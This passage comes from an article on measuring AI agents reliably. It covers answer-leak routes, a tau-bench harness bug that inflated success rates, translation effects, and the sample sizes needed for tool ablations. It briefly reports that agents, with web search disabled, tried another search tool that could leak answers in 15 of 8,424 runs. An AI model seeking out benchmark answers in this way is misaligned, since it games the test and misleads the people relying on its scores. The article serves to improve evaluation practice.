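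Blocking every route by which answers can leak is hard. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding each project's history and blocking GitHub, and warns that these fixes may be incomplete. Rodionov switched off web search and restricted the agent's network access, then found that another search tool was still available. Agents had tried it in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and Rodionov discarded every batch of results that contained such an attempt. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, checked three possible leak routes (training data, searches and the harness) in each of nine setups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They could not confirm that any of the 27 routes was closed.

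### A grader that passed almost everything

Graders can have bugs. The grader in τ-bench, the customer service test, works out the correct final state of the database by resetting it and replaying a reference solution, then leaves the database in that state. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own software, which reads the result only once. But *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports that its harness graded each run again after the session had ended, in effect comparing the reference solution with itself.

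Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, and the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The size of the drop varied by agent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.0% to 64.4% and from first place to third, while Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% and took the lead. A faulty grader that pushes scores close to 100% can also hide a real gain from a tool.

Three simple checks would catch many such bugs. An agent that does nothing should fail, the reference solution should pass, and grading the same run twice should give the same result.

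The study also shows how far scores can move when the tools stay the same. Chen translated the documents that the agents read into Chinese, left the tools' functions and the database contents unchanged, and used the corrected grading:

| Translated into Chinese | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | +9.6 points |
| Error messages only | +5.2 points |
| Customer service policy only | +5.1 points |
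| All three | +5.6 points |

With the translated tool descriptions, the share of runs that stalled in a series of nearly empty replies fell from 9.8% to 0.7%. This drop is almost as large as the gain in success, so most of the gain may come from fewer stalls. Chen ran the English arm earlier than the arms with one translated document, so a change in the models between the two periods could also have contributed. Running all the arms at the same time, in shuffled order, avoids this problem.

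### How many tasks a comparison needs

Even a flawless experiment gives a slightly different answer on each new set of tasks. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For one arm with success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which is 5 points when *p* is 50% and *n* is 100. When we subtract one independent score from another, the squares of their standard errors add. A tool gain involves two cells, so its standard error is 5 × √2, or about 7 points. An interaction involves four cells, so its standard error is 5 × √4, or 10 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side.

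| | Tool gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with 100 tasks per cell | 7 points | 10 points |
| 95% interval | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| Tasks per cell for an interval of ±5 points | about 770 | about 1,540 |
| Total runs for that interval | about 1,540 | about 6,150 |

In the first section's calculator example, the interaction was 20 points. If each of the four cells used its own 100 problems, the interval would run from about 3 to 37 points. The weaker model's gain of 30 points from the calculator would be much clearer, with an interval from about 17 to 43.

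Interactions are often smaller than the gains they modify, so measuring them takes even more data. Measuring an interaction half as large as the tool gain with the same relative precision takes eight times as many tasks per cell and 16 times as many runs in total.

An interval of ±5 points is also too wide to detect a 5-point gain reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a 5-point gain, that takes about 1,570 tasks per cell.

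### What scoring the same tasks saves

These figures assume that every cell has its own tasks. Giving both arms the same tasks removes the luck of one arm getting easier ones, and only tasks whose mark changes add to the uncertainty. With *r* repaired tasks and *b* broken ones out of *n*, the standard error of the tool gain is

√(*r* + *b* − (*r* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*.

We can apply this to the two invented tools from the section on ablations, which each raised the score from 50 to 60 out of 100.

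| | 10 repaired, 0 broken | 25 repaired, 15 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with separate tasks | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |
| Standard error with the same tasks | 3.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 95% interval for the 10-point gain | 4 to 16 | −2 to 22 |
| Tasks needed for ±5 points | about 140 | about 600 |

Pairing by task greatly reduces the data needed when the tool changes few results, but reduces it very little when the tool changes many. For an interaction, the experimenter calculates the interaction contrast for each task and then the standard error of the average contrast.

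Using similar tasks helps less than reusing the same ones. Yang, Qin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 three guesses to name a file that a bug's actual fix had changed. It succeeded on 71% of 100 SWE-bench Verified bugs and 61% of 100 similar bugs from the same projects. The interval for the 10-point gap ran from −3 to +23 points, so they treated the gap as inconclusive.

Even when both arms use the same tasks, a typical benchmark can reveal only fairly large differences. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that build video games, has 84 core tasks. For the median pair of models, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 9.2 points.

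### Why repeated runs matter

Chance affects both the selection of tasks and the outcome of each run. With *T* tasks and *R* runs of each task in each arm, the squared standard error of the tool gain is roughly

*A*/*T* + *B*/(*T* × *R*),

where *A* measures how much the true gain differs between tasks and *B* measures run-to-run noise. Repeating runs shrinks only the second term, so it can't replace adding tasks.

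*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows variation both between tasks and between repeated runs. A small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in two separate sessions, and succeeded in 103 of the 512 runs in one session and 97 of the 512 in the other. It solved 10 of the tasks in all eight attempts and 83 in none. Treating the 512 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 points for one session's score. The actual run-to-run standard error is 1.01 points, because the outcome of most tasks is nearly certain.

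That smaller figure applies only to those 128 tasks. Predicting the agent's score on other tasks of the same kind requires allowing for the large differences between tasks, which raises the standard error to about 3 points. The ordinary formula therefore gives a standard error that is too large for rerunning this benchmark and too small for generalizing from it.

For comparing two agents on a fixed benchmark, the usual approximation is

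runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ difference to detect)².

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, where a run is one full pass through the benchmark. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

Comparisons on a single task are noisier because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Repeated runs of one pairing varied more than the six pairings' averages did. When two pairings that shared a model were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

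With about 50 runs per cell, they could also measure an interaction between model and harness. Their score is the chance that the finished program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Moving to a larger model raised this score by 0.0152 in the Pi harness and by 0.0055 in the OpenCode harness, an interaction of 0.0097 (interval 0.0040 to 0.0155). They chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference was no longer clear when they tested the same programs on flights from a later year.

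### Claims that small ablations can't support

Many ablations use 100 tasks or fewer and report that a tool "made no difference". Suppose that removing a tool changes the result on 15 of 100 tasks, with about as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass. The measured gain is near zero, but the 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points, so the tool could raise or lower the score by 5 points.

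Showing that two arms are equivalent requires choosing a margin in advance and then finding that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Gringras chose a margin of 2 points. The ReAct harness lowered pooled safety by 0.8 points, and the interval for the equivalence test, 0.3 to 1.2 points, fell within that margin. The test used about 15,000 answers per arm.

Researchers can also overestimate their precision. An early draft of the design in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) put the smallest detectable difference at 4 to 5 points. The corrected figure is 8 to 10 points, for 288 paired cases from 144 tasks with three runs per arm. Showing equivalence within 5 points could take about 1,500 effective pairs.

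A large number of runs can make it easy to overlook how few tasks were tested. Chen's translation experiment had 1,080 runs in each arm but only 30 tasks, so Chen calculated the intervals from 30 task averages. Translating the tool descriptions alone reduced stalled runs by 1.1 points more than translating all three documents, and the interval excluded zero. But the design had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference that small. When a design with so little power produces a significant result, the estimate is usually too large, because only an exaggerated difference would have reached significance.

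Testing many tools also raises the risk of false findings. If an experimenter removes ten useless tools one at a time and tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Retesting the tools that seemed to matter on new tasks would eliminate most of these false findings.
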